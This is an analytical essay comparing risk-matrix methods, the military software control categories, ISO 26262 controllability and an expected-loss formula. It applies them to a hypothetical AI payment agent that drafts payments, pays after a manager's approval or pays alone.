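A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid pattern, with four High cells in the corner. Even these matrices can put risks in the wrong order, because the conditions guarantee the correct order only between Low and High. In the table above, an event with a probability of 1 and a severity of 0.3 is rated Low, while an event with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 is rated Medium, even though the product of probability and severity is 0.30 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

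The military matrix meets the first condition if assessors use the probabilities in its appendix, but it doesn't have the pattern Cox derived, in which every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column is Low. In the military matrix, five of those eight cells are Medium, including the one for an Improbable catastrophe. This departure seems sensible, because Cox's severity scale stops at 1, whereas a catastrophe in the military matrix can be of any size, and few engineers would want to rate a one-in-two-million chance of a nuclear accident as Low. Breaking one of Cox's conditions therefore doesn't prove that a matrix is badly designed, though it does mean that its ratings shouldn't be read as a ranking by expected loss.

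### The payment agent on the military matrix

If the payment agent stays in service for ten years, its ordinary wrong payments are rated Medium in all three settings. They are the only rated risk when the agent just drafts payments. The repeating fault adds a second Medium risk when a manager approves each payment, and a Serious risk when the agent pays alone. Anyone comparing these ratings would pick drafting as the safest setting, even though its expected loss is $400,000 a year, against $210,000 for paying after approval.

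The ratings don't reflect this because the Frequent category, like Catastrophic, has no upper limit. Letting the agent pay after approval saves the company $240,000 a year on ordinary errors, but this doesn't change the rating. The repeating fault adds $50,000 a year, which does appear, as a second Medium rating.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, illustrates the same error by applying Cox's example of two fuel leaks to an older edition of the military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both are rated Frequent. The small leak is Negligible in severity, so its risk is Medium, while the large one is at least Marginal, so its risk is High. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, over five times as much as the large one. This weakness matters particularly for automated systems,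 because they can make small errors faster than any clerk could.

The ratings of the payment agent also depend on how the assessor measures likelihood. With an independent one-in-ten chance each year, the repeating fault has a 65% chance of occurring at least once in ten years. That is Occasional under the standard's verbal definitions but Frequent under the numbers in the appendix, where Frequent starts at 10%. The Department of Defense also lets assessors measure frequency against something other than service life, such as flight hours or missile firings. Payments would be the natural choice for this agent. If the company makes 10,000 payments a year, the fault has a one-in-100,000 chance per payment, which is Remote.

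| How the assessor measures likelihood | Agent drafts, clerk pays | Agent pays after approval | Agent pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal definitions, each error separate | Errors Medium | Errors Medium, fault Medium | Errors Medium, fault Serious |
| Verbal definitions, a year's errors as one loss | Errors Serious | Errors Serious, fault Medium | Errors Medium, fault Serious |
| Numbers, over ten years | Errors Medium | Errors Medium, fault Serious | Errors Medium, fault High |
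| Numbers, per payment | Errors Medium | Errors Low, fault Medium | Errors Low, fault Medium |
| Expected loss a year | $400,000 | $210,000 | $540,000 |

All four methods are defensible readings of the standard. Under two of them, the agent's worst rating rises by one level when the manager stops approving payments. Under the other two, the rating doesn't change, although expected loss more than doubles. Paying after approval isn't clearly the safest arrangement under any of them.

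A company with only $300,000 in the bank could still have good reason to prefer drafting, because a single $500,000 fault would ruin it. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) makes this a general criticism of matrices, arguing that probability and loss aren't enough because a decision also depends on how much the decision maker wants to avoid each loss. Matrices deal with this through the colours of their cells, which don't reflect the decision maker's preferences if somebody else chose them.

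Wall gives the example of two decision makers with the same forecast of the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years. One treats any cost above 20 units as a loss and finds the risk significant. The other counts only costs above about 28 units as losses and finds it insignificant. Wall also uses a formula from psychology in which larger losses feel worse, but not proportionally so. With his illustrative exponent of 0.7, a loss ten times as large feels only five times as bad. The formula may describe how people choose, but it would be a poor guide for a company deciding whether to risk a $5 million fault.

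Wall's point slightly weakens Cox's claim that such rankings are wrong, since a ranking that disagrees with expected loss may suit someone who fears large losses. But it doesn't justify the military ratings, which ignore the company's bank balance and so would suit the company only by chance.

### Scores and the choice of scale

Many organisations give their likelihood and severity categories numerical scores and multiply them. This adds further arbitrary choices, although the numbers look more precise than words. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example from oil drilling, where a crew might lose drilling fluid, lose control of the well, or have a blowout. Each likelihood and each severity gets a score from 1 to 6, with 6 as the worst. Some companies instead use 1 as the worst, so the lowest product has the highest priority. The last column of the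 table shows the scores reversed.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $1 million to $5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5 million to $20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

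The blowout has moved from last place to first, though nothing about the well has changed. Expected loss supports ranking the blowout first. In another of their examples, Thomas and colleagues put the cost of a rare disaster at $250 million. A blowout of that size would have an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the loss of fluid can't exceed $2 million. Under the more common practice of using 6 as the worst score, the crew would attend to the blowout last.

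Thomas and colleagues examined 30 papers by petroleum engineers that recommended risk matrices as best practice. Every one broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, a rare disaster in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than anything in the red cells. An AI agent with wide permissions and little supervision could easily pose the same kind of risk.

The limits between categories are also arbitrary. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the same research, reports that widening or narrowing the categories changed the priorities for most ways of scoring. The military standard made such a change in its 2012 edition, which raised the dollar limits for severity, so some losses dropped into a lower category without becoming any smaller.

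The same team measured distortion with the "lie factor", which Edward Tufte devised for charts that show quantities out of proportion to their size. In the drilling matrix, a loss of $3 million scores 4 and one of $250 million scores 6, so a loss 83 times as large gets a score only 1.5 times as high. The distortion varies across a matrix, so a reader can't mentally correct for it.

It is less clear how badly published matrices do on this measure. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a report of a talk by Bratvold, states that the team found lie factors above one in all of some 1,300 papers. JPT reports that none of the 30 papers in the review gave enough figures to calculate the factor. The drilling example is sound either way, but the claim about 1,300 papers needs better support.

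Krisper collects 24 problems with risk matrices and sorts them by the stage of an assessment at which they arise, from choosing what to rate to acting on the result. Several concern arithmetic. The numbers on a rating scale show only an order, so multiplying them has no more meaning than multiplying "likely" by "severe". Others concern information that a rating leaves out. An assessor who thinks the repeating fault could happen once a year or once a century still has to choose one row, and readers of the rating can't tell how unsure the assessor was.

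A borderline choice between two ratings can change how much work a product takes to develop. In ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. One category covers situations that arise "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that arise once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises six times a year could arguably go in either. The choice can change the safety level, and Krisper estimates that moving down one level, from D to C, can halve the development effort.

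Some of Krisper's 24 objections are weaker. Krisper objects to methods that lower a risk score when a failure is easy to detect, because detection doesn't make the hazard less severe. But detection does lower the propagation probability, which is one of the main things automation changes. Krisper also recommends that assessors always use quantitative methods instead, but concedes that these methods can leave out important factors too and that somebody still has to choose how much risk to tolerate.

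### Fixed categories in law

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. *Taking AI risks seriously* (Novelli et al., 2023) argues that the law can misjudge the size of a risk because these categories are static and depend on broad fields of use. It proposes that assessors instead estimate the risk in specific scenarios from factors such as the hazard, the people exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, as climate scientists do.

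Classifying systems by field misses most differences in the degree of automation. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is in a high-risk field, and so is software that rejects applicants without a recruiter seeing them. The agent that pays suppliers isn't in a listed field, so removing the manager's approval wouldn't make it high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 takes some account of automation, because a system in a listed field can escape the high-risk category if, for instance, it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Beyond that exception, a company can automate more of a task without changing the system's category.

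A legislator could answer that with fixed categories, companies know in advance which rules they must follow, and that a law requiring a new calculation for every scenario would be slow to apply and easy to manipulate. These are reasonable grounds for using categories to decide who must carry out a careful assessment, but not for using the category as the assessment.

### How often matrices mislead in practice

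Cox proved that matrices can mislead, but not how often they do. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Cox had found little rigorous research on the question. Neither offers a study that tracks losses in organisations with and without matrices. When Bratvold presented the criticisms, some people from the industry replied that matrices were still good for communication, and Bratvold answered that they lead to the wrong conversation. Thomas and colleagues allow that a matrix may be better than nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. Matrices remain in use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the common techniques for assessing the most capable AI systems.

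The best reply to Cox is a test on real data. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) examined 12 infections that a patient might catch from donated blood in Canada, using figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency, which for most of the infections was the share of donors who carried them, ranged from fewer than one in a million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia, to 90% for the usually mild Epstein-Barr virus. The paper assigned severity values from 10 to 100,000 based on complications, deaths and available treatment.

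The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so these were the conditions in which Cox expected trouble. The matrix still put the 12 infections in the right order, in that every Medium risk was larger than every Low one. Epstein-Barr, rated Medium, had a product of 90, while the largest product among the Low risks was 3. Range compression was as bad as Cox had said, because the Low risks differed by a factor of a thousand, from 0.003 to 3.

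Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four invented hazards. They generated these from a curve fitted to the 12 infections, to fill the gap between the rare and common ones. Two of the invented hazards were rated Medium with products of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus, a real infection, was rated Low with a product of 3. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that organisations should use matrices to inform decisions but not dictate them.

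The severity values are a matter of judgement, but the absence of a reversal doesn't depend on their exact size. HIV was rated Low because so few donors carried it. Vatanpour and colleagues treated one HIV infection as 1,000 times as bad as one infection with cytomegalovirus, the smaller of the two Medium risks. Somebody could argue for a much higher figure, but it would have to exceed 400,000 before HIV had the larger product of likelihood and severity.

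The test is less reassuring for automated systems. Twelve infections are a small sample, and only two were rated Medium. None was rated higher, which Vatanpour and colleagues attribute to years of effort to make blood transfusions safer. They had to invent hazards to fill a gap in the middle of the range, where events are neither very rare nor very common. An agent in a new job may well have failures there, because nobody has yet spent years removing them. The repeating payment fault, at once in ten years, is an example. The blood services also knew how common each infection was, whereas a company often has to guess how frequently a new agent will fail.

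Better inputs can solve part of the problem. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a framework that bases the ratings in hazard warnings on probabilistic forecasts. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against the weather every day, but a company gets almost no such feedback on a fault that occurs once in ten years.

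Vatanpour and colleagues advise anyone who uses a matrix to consider first whether frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated. The payment company could have spotted this correlation in a few minutes, because its common errors cost $2,000 each and its rare fault could cost $5 million. Where data exist, they also recommend calculating the risks and comparing the results with the matrix's ratings. For that, the company needs the frequency and cost of each kind of failure in each setting, and it can use those figures to work out the expected loss without a matrix.

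## Replacing likelihood with the degree of control

To calculate the expected loss, the payment company needs to know how often its agent will fail, but it can only guess how often the repeating fault will occur. The US military has the same problem with the software in its vehicles and weapons. It leaves likelihood out at first and grades software by how much the software controls and whether anything could stop it in time.

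The Department of Defense explains in section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E, the standard that contains the military risk matrix, that an assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because the chance that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from historical data. A manufacturer can run a thousand identical pumps until they break to measure how long they last. But software doesn't wear out. It repeats the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, and how often they arise depends on where people use it. Most software also has a single application, so there are rarely many similar programs to learn from.

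Assessors rate severity as usual, but they replace likelihood with a software control category. This category reflects how independently the software acts, what it is authorized to do and what safeguards are in place.

| Category | What the software does | What could stop a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment | No person or other system can detect the failure and step in safely |
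| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | Independent safeguards, or the operator, have enough time to respond |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions | The operator doesn't have to act to prevent an accident |
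| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | Nothing needs stopping |

Programs with almost identical code could have different degrees of control over a fuel tank. A program that controls the pump filling the tank is autonomous if the tank could burst before anyone noticed a problem, and semi-autonomous if a separate pressure switch has time to cut the power. A program that only records fuel levels to help staff plan deliveries is influential.

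### From control to required work

A second table combines the category with severity to give a software criticality index, on which 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
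| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum analysis and testing that developers must do before anyone can judge how much the software adds to the risk. The Department of Defense states that this matrix "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like a risk matrix. An index of 1 requires engineers to examine the software very thoroughly but doesn't make the design unacceptable.

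| Index | Required work | Risk level recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no safety role | Not a safety risk |

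If developers skip any of this work, the programme manager has to decide, and record, whether to pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment so that somebody can accept the risk at the level in the last column. Unexamined software with an index of 1 therefore counts as a High risk, however good it is. This default seems fair when nobody knows how often the software will fail, and it encourages the manager to find out.

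Likelihood plays little part even after the work is complete. An optional appendix to the standard gives example criteria for rating any defects that remain, based largely on how many independent barriers remain between the defect and an accident. A barrier can be an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action, or it can be something a person does. For a Catastrophic or Critical accident, the risk is High if no barriers remain, Serious if one does, Medium if two do and Low if three do.

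### The index for the payment agent

The categories are meant for hazardous equipment, but they can be applied to the payment agent by treating the company's bank account as the equipment. The repeating fault could cost $5 million if nobody intervened, so its severity is Critical.

| Setting | Control category | Index | Risk level if the work is skipped | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
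| Agent drafts, clerk pays | 4. Influential | 4 | Low | $400,000 |
| Agent pays after approval | 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 3 | Medium | $210,000 |
| Agent pays alone | 1. Autonomous | 1 | High | $540,000 |

Unlike a fixed score, the index changes whenever the agent's authority does. When the manager stops approving payments, the company has to analyse the design and the code as well as the requirements and architecture. OWASP's scores for the same three settings differed by only half a point out of ten. The index also doesn't require an estimate of how often the fault occurs, so the company can work it out before the agent makes any payments.

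The assessor has to use the same severity throughout. If a manager approved payments, the repeating fault would cost only $500,000, which is Marginal. Using that figure would count the approval twice, once in the severity and again in the category, and would lower the index for paying after approval to 4, the same as for drafting.

Like the ordinary matrix, the index makes drafting look safest, because the $2,000 errors are Negligible and get an index of 4 in every setting. This does little harm if the company uses the index only to plan its testing, since its accounts already show the small errors.

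### Why approval is hard to classify

Paying after approval is in category 3 because the agent issues a command that a manager must complete. But the category also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and one manager provides no redundancy. If the manager hurriedly approves a bad payment, nothing else will stop it.

The manager's check may not be independent of the agent either. Suppose the agent reads each invoice, writes a summary and puts a green tick beside the account number. A manager who approves payments from the summary is checking the agent's work against the agent's own description of it. If the agent has misread the invoice, the summary will contain the same error.

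Category 2 doesn't fit well, because semi-autonomous software can act without anyone's permission and the safeguards have to interrupt it. A cautious assessor might still choose it, since a single approval falls short of category 3. The index would then be 2, the company would have to analyse the agent's design too, and skipping the work would count as a Serious risk. A second check could justify category 3, such as the bank holding any payment to a changed account until somebody had phoned the supplier.

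The difference between drafting and approval is also smaller than the categories make it seem. A clerk who copies the agent's draft into the bank's website without reading it protects the company no better than a manager who approves a payment without reading it. In both cases no money moves until a person acts, but only the clerk's agent is classed as influential.

The degree of control also depends on how long a person has to intervene. If the agent paid invoices automatically unless the manager objected within a day, it would plausibly be semi-autonomous. If the manager had only two seconds to object, it would be autonomous in practice, because nobody can check an invoice that quickly.

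### How the car industry rates control

The car industry's ISO 26262 deals with this problem in more detail. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It doesn't measure how often the fault occurs, so this method also leaves the likelihood of failure out of the classification. Controllability is how easily the driver, or somebody else on the road, could avoid the harm.

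The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. In the standard's table, ratings that add up to 10 give level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a fault in a steering system could send a car into oncoming traffic. Somebody could die, so the severity is S3, and cars meet oncoming traffic very often, so the exposure is E4.

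| Controllability | Share of people who could usually avoid the harm | Example | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | More than 99% | The steering motor is weak and the driver is holding the wheel | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | The driver is watching the road but has to take hold of the wheel first | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | The driver is asleep, or the car has no driver | D |

The fault has the same severity and exposure in every row, so the required level rises from B to D only because the driver becomes less able to intervene.

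Controllability is close to the propagation probability. Under 1% of people would fail to prevent the harm at C1, up to 10% at C2 and more than 10% at C3, so each class allows roughly ten times as many failures to become accidents as the one before. The military categories depend on whether a safeguard exists and has time to work. The ISO 26262 classes also depend on how often people would succeed, which engineers can partly test. Under the standard, a trial in which all 20 drivers avoid the accident is reasonable evidence for C2. Twenty successes can't show that 99% of drivers would cope, so a C1 rating depends more on expert judgement.

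The payment company could apply this idea by adding fake wrong payments to the manager's queue and counting how many the manager rejected. A manager who caught 199 out of 200 would deserve much more credit than one who caught 120, although the military definitions would put both in the same category.

ISO 26262 also has gaps. Its C3 rating covers both a driver who would avoid 85% of crashes and a car with no driver, so removing the driver may not change the rating. The overall scale stops at level D, however many people the vehicle carries. The standard sets a numerical target for random hardware faults, which at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but for software it only lists methods.

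*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how military programmes could use the car standard, partly because MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which safety measures suit which level of risk. But the two scales don't match exactly. A potentially fatal fault that nobody could control would have a military index of 1 even if it mattered only in rare situations. In a car, the same fault would need only level B if its exposure were E2.

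### Adapting the categories to machine learning

Analysing the code works well for ordinary software. If a program pays an invoice when it matches an order and the supplier's account is known, an engineer can read that rule and test it. One common method, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition affects the result by itself. Three tests are enough here, one with both conditions met and one for each condition failing alone. A neural network has no such rules to read. Its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, often millions or more, and an engineer can learn little about what it will do from the code that runs it.

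Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) examined this problem for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They found that engineers can assign the severity, category and index of a machine learning function the same way they would for any other software. But if the index is 1, engineers probably can't complete all the required work.

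They therefore recommend giving the function less authority. Software that controls hazardous equipment or supplies safety-critical information can be in category 3 at best. If an accident would be Catastrophic, putting the software in category 3 lowers the requirement from index 1 to index 2, which doesn't require code analysis.

Their test case was a fictional pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages, where handing a package to the wrong person would be a Catastrophic accident. A neural network, trained partly on artificial images, recognises the recipient from the side. Under their recommendations, engineers would first ask whether conventional code could do the job. They would then record whether the network's decision could be checked by a person or by a conventional system, such as a keypad on which the recipient had to enter a code. If no check is possible, the engineers should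 document the network's expected success rate and the source of its training data, and say whether outsiders will review them.

This is good advice, because a keypad can stop a wrong delivery even if nobody understands the network. But the Navy still wouldn't know how often the network mistakes one person for another. Moving to index 2 also removes only the most obviously impossible task, because index 2 still requires analysis of the design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such analysis means when the developers barely understand how a network works.

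The Army has started to adapt the method too. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel describes how the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command plans to revise its software rules for AI, including the criteria for control authority and the rigour of the work. The office distinguishes six levels of AI, from assisting a person to making decisions that nobody can override. It expected to receive systems for approval at every level except the last, and the boundary between that level and the others is roughly the one between autonomous and semi-autonomous software.

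### The slow revision of the standard

These adaptations are happening outside the main standard. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for defence companies, noted that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The September 2023 amendment, Change 1, addressed civilian harm instead. DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that it added a definition of civilian harm that includes damage to civilian property and, where practicable, disruption of essential services. Programmes also have to identify any requirements for limiting such harm.

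The plan behind the amendment called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. An abort system could move software out of the autonomous category, because somebody could then intervene. But the changes Hales lists don't alter the categories.

The successor, MIL-STD-882F, has been slow to arrive. US agencies must use non-government standards where practical, so a working group first looked for a replacement. It identified 31 candidates, found only one worth evaluating fully and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. In October 2024, 882F still needed approval. After approval, the Air Force would publish it in increments and then start on 882G, according to DeLuca and Vega. Mutuel lists AI and machine learning among the subjects for 882F. The Pentagon has also planned an online course in AI safety for engineers,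 based on Change 1 and separate guidance on machine learning, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association.

Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of local rules for a group of Air Force test facilities, still uses the five categories from 2012 but labels them A to E instead of 1 to 5. It also reduces the levels of work to three and treats software that would be a Serious risk as High. Software with an index of 2 therefore needs code analysis, which the main standard requires only for an index of 1.

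That local change would undo much of the Navy advice. A neural network that could cause a Catastrophic accident would still need code analysis even after its designers had moved it to category 3. The stricter rule is reasonable for conventional software, but the developers of a neural network probably can't complete that analysis. The programme manager would then have to ask somebody to accept a High risk, which may be the most honest thing to do.

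### What the degree of control leaves out

An official can't tell from a completed checklist how often the software will go wrong, because the Department of Defense gives no failure rate that software with a particular index should achieve. Two teams can both complete every task for index 1, and one may find all the dangerous defects while the other finds half. More analysis and testing should usually find more defects, but the Department claims only that the likelihood of an accident "may be reduced".

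Counting barriers has a similar weakness. Suppose a defect has three independent barriers behind it and each misses half of all failures. One failure in eight gets past all three, but the appendix would rate the risk Low. With a single barrier that misses only one failure in a thousand, 1/125 as many get through, yet the appendix would rate the risk Serious. The appendix refers to "functioning" barriers, and an assessor could fairly refuse to count ones that miss half of all failures, but would need to know their failure rates to do so.

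Of all barriers, people are the ones whose effectiveness is easiest to overstate. A company could add an approval button, argue that this moves its agent from index 1 to index 3, and so avoid analysing the agent's design and code. If the manager then approves everything, the company knows less about the agent and is hardly any better protected. The definition of category 3 rules this out by requiring redundant and independent safeguards, but the company saves money by reading the definition loosely.

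Arnold Engineering Development Complex limits how far a human check can lower the likelihood rating of an accident. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If a safety measure that is supposed to lower a risk substantially depends on a person, assessors can't rate the likelihood below Occasional, which means one failure in 100 to 999 cycles. On the main military matrix, a Critical accident that is Occasional is a Serious risk, so a manager's approval could not bring the payment fault below Serious. The limit is crude, because one person may be a hundred times as reliable as another and both would still fall within that range of error probabilities. It is still better than assuming that every check works, and other organisations could easily copy it.

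Two systems with the same authority can also fail at very different rates. Suppose two companies each let an agent make 10,000 payments a year without approval. One agent sends 20 to the wrong account and the other sends 2,000. At $2,000 each, the first company loses $40,000 and the second loses $4 million, but both agents are autonomous and have the same index.

A defender of the method would reply that the index determines how thoroughly engineers should look for faults, not what they will find. This reply works well for common errors, since a day of testing would expose an agent that gets one payment in five wrong. It is less convincing for the repeating fault, because even thorough testing may not distinguish a fault that occurs once in ten years from one that occurs once in a hundred.

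Leaving out likelihood is awkward when engineers have to combine software with other causes of an accident. They often do this with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident and how probable each failure is. A 2018 presentation to the National Defense Industrial Association quotes a rule that engineers must set the probability of a software failure to 1 if they have no supporting analysis, which means assuming that the software will fail.

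The payment company could do the same and assume that the repeating fault will happen every year. Paying after approval would then appear to cost $660,000 a year, made up of $160,000 in ordinary errors and $500,000 from the fault. The company would choose drafting, which would still cost $400,000. But paying after approval is cheaper as long as the fault has less than a 48% chance of occurring each year. The company can make this choice without knowing whether the true figure is 5% or 10%, because both are well below 48%.

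## Calculating expected loss at each degree of automation

The payment company could choose between drafting and approval with only a rough idea of how often its agent would fail, because it knew what each arrangement would cost. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for making such comparisons at any degree of automation:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

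F stands for a failure of the system, H for harm, S for severity and A for the degree of automation, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(F) is the probability that the system gets a decision wrong. P(H | F, A) is the propagation probability, which is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the degree of automation is A. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. Of these three factors, only P(H | F, A) depends on the degree of automation.

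### Where the formula comes from

A decision either causes harm or it doesn't, so:

expected loss = E[loss | H] × P(H) + E[loss | no H] × P(no H)

Srivastava and Sah assume that nobody loses anything unless harm occurs, which removes the second term. They then split the probability of harm according to whether the system failed:

P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F | A)

They assume that harm occurs only after a failure, which again removes the second term. Finally, they assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on the degree of automation, so P(F | A) equals P(F). Substituting this into the first equation gives the formula.

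The formula also assumes that harm is, on average, equally severe at every degree of automation, because severity appears in it as E[S | H], without an A. Srivastava and Sah's theorem doesn't list this assumption. When they calculate how expected loss changes with automation, they justify holding severity constant by citing their assumption about the failure rate, which doesn't concern severity.

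The paper's most useful result is probably a way to measure the propagation probability. If a failure does harm only when somebody or something acts on it, and acting on it always does harm, then the propagation probability is the share of failed outputs that are carried out. A bank can measure this by logging which bad decisions its reviewers stop and which go through. Acting on a failure doesn't always do harm, since a supplier who is paid twice may send the money back, but a company could count how often that happens and adjust the figure.

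Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that uses AI to decide on 1,000 credit applications a month. With low automation, people review every approval above $10,000.

| | High automation (A = 0.9) | Low automation (A = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3% | 3% |
| Propagation probability | 85% | 15% |
| Average loss when harm occurs | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
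| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Review cuts the expected loss by $1,050,000 a month. If it costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off. These numbers are invented to show how to use the formula and don't measure how much safer review makes lending.

### The cheapest degree of automation

Human review isn't always worth its cost, so Srivastava and Sah add the costs of running the automation and of human oversight to the expected loss, then look for the degree of automation, A, with the lowest total. At that point, a little more automation would save as much in running and oversight costs as it would add in expected loss.

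The credit example has only two settings, so finding a minimum requires three more assumptions: the propagation probability rises linearly between the two settings, the automation itself costs the same throughout, and review costs $1,000 × (1 − A)² per application, far more than in the original example.

| A | Review cost | Expected loss | Total per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $810 | $225 | $1,035 |
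| 0.34 | $436 | $540 | $976 |
| 0.5 | $250 | $750 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $10 | $1,275 | $1,285 |

The lender's total cost is lowest when the degree of automation, A, is about 0.34. At that point, raising A by 0.01 saves about $13 in review costs and adds about $13 in expected loss. If the average loss were $100,000 instead of $50,000, the total cost would be lowest with no automation.

This method finds the minimum only if the curves have the right shape. If propagation jumps, for instance when the last reviewer leaves, a point where the two changes balance may be cheaper than its neighbours but not the cheapest overall. Srivastava and Sah list the shape of the propagation curve as an open question. Most companies choose between a few arrangements, so they can compare the totals directly. The manager's approval lowers the payment company's expected loss by $330,000 a year, so it is worth keeping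 as long as it costs less than that.

Srivastava and Sah also conclude that highly automated systems need a larger share of the safety budget for oversight and a smaller share for improving the model, because they argue that reducing propagation has a larger benefit when propagation is high. The formula doesn't imply this. In the highly automated credit system, cutting either the failure rate or propagation by a tenth saves $127.50 per decision, so the lender should choose whichever cut is cheaper. Their advice may still suit a company that has worked on its model for years and spent almost nothing on oversight, since it can probably still improve oversight cheaply.

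### Letting failure rate and severity change

Most disagreements about automation are about whether it makes failures rarer and whether it makes them worse. Srivastava and Sah hold the likelihood and severity of failures constant. Under their assumptions, automation can lower the total cost, but it can lower the expected loss only by making failures easier to catch.

A more general version lets all three factors depend on A:

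L(A) = f(A) × p(A) × s(A)

Here L is expected loss per decision, f is the failure rate, p is the propagation probability and s is the average severity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L = log f + log p + log s

Differentiating each term with respect to log A gives its elasticity, the percentage by which it changes when A rises by 1%. So:

elasticity of L = elasticity of f + elasticity of p + elasticity of s

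Srivastava and Sah include only the middle term on the right-hand side. When all three terms are included, a small increase in automation lowers expected loss whenever the failure rate falls by a larger percentage than propagation and severity together rise. In the credit example, the average elasticity of propagation between the two settings is about 0.79, so the elasticity of the failure rate would have to be −0.79 or lower for automation to be no riskier.

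Since the scale for A is somewhat arbitrary, it is easier to compare the settings directly. Propagation is about 5.7 times as high with high automation (85 ÷ 15). The expected loss would therefore be the same in both settings if high automation cut the failure rate by that factor, from 3% to about 0.53%. The required failure rate changes if the lender takes other effects into account.

| What the lender also takes into account | Failure rate at which high automation is no worse |
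|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.53% |
| Review costs $100 per application | 0.76% |
| Harm is twice as severe with high automation | 0.26% |
| High automation brings five times as many applications, and the lender compares monthly losses | 0.11% |

Removing the reviewers wouldn't in itself make the AI more accurate. But a lender may test a system more thoroughly before letting it decide alone, as Srivastava and Sah acknowledge. They also note that a highly automated system may handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases, which would raise the failure rate. Their paper proposes ways to test these effects on incident data but doesn't carry out the tests.

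The assumption that harm requires a system failure also matters, because it implies that reviewers never turn a good decision into a bad one. In the credit example, the AI gets 97% of decisions right. If reviewers wrongly reversed 2.2% of those, and each mistake cost $50,000, review would add about $1,050 in expected loss per decision and cancel out its benefit. A wrongly refused loan probably costs the lender much less than $50,000, so this doesn't show that review is useless. But a lender that measures only how many mistakes its reviewers catch will overestimate the benefit of review.

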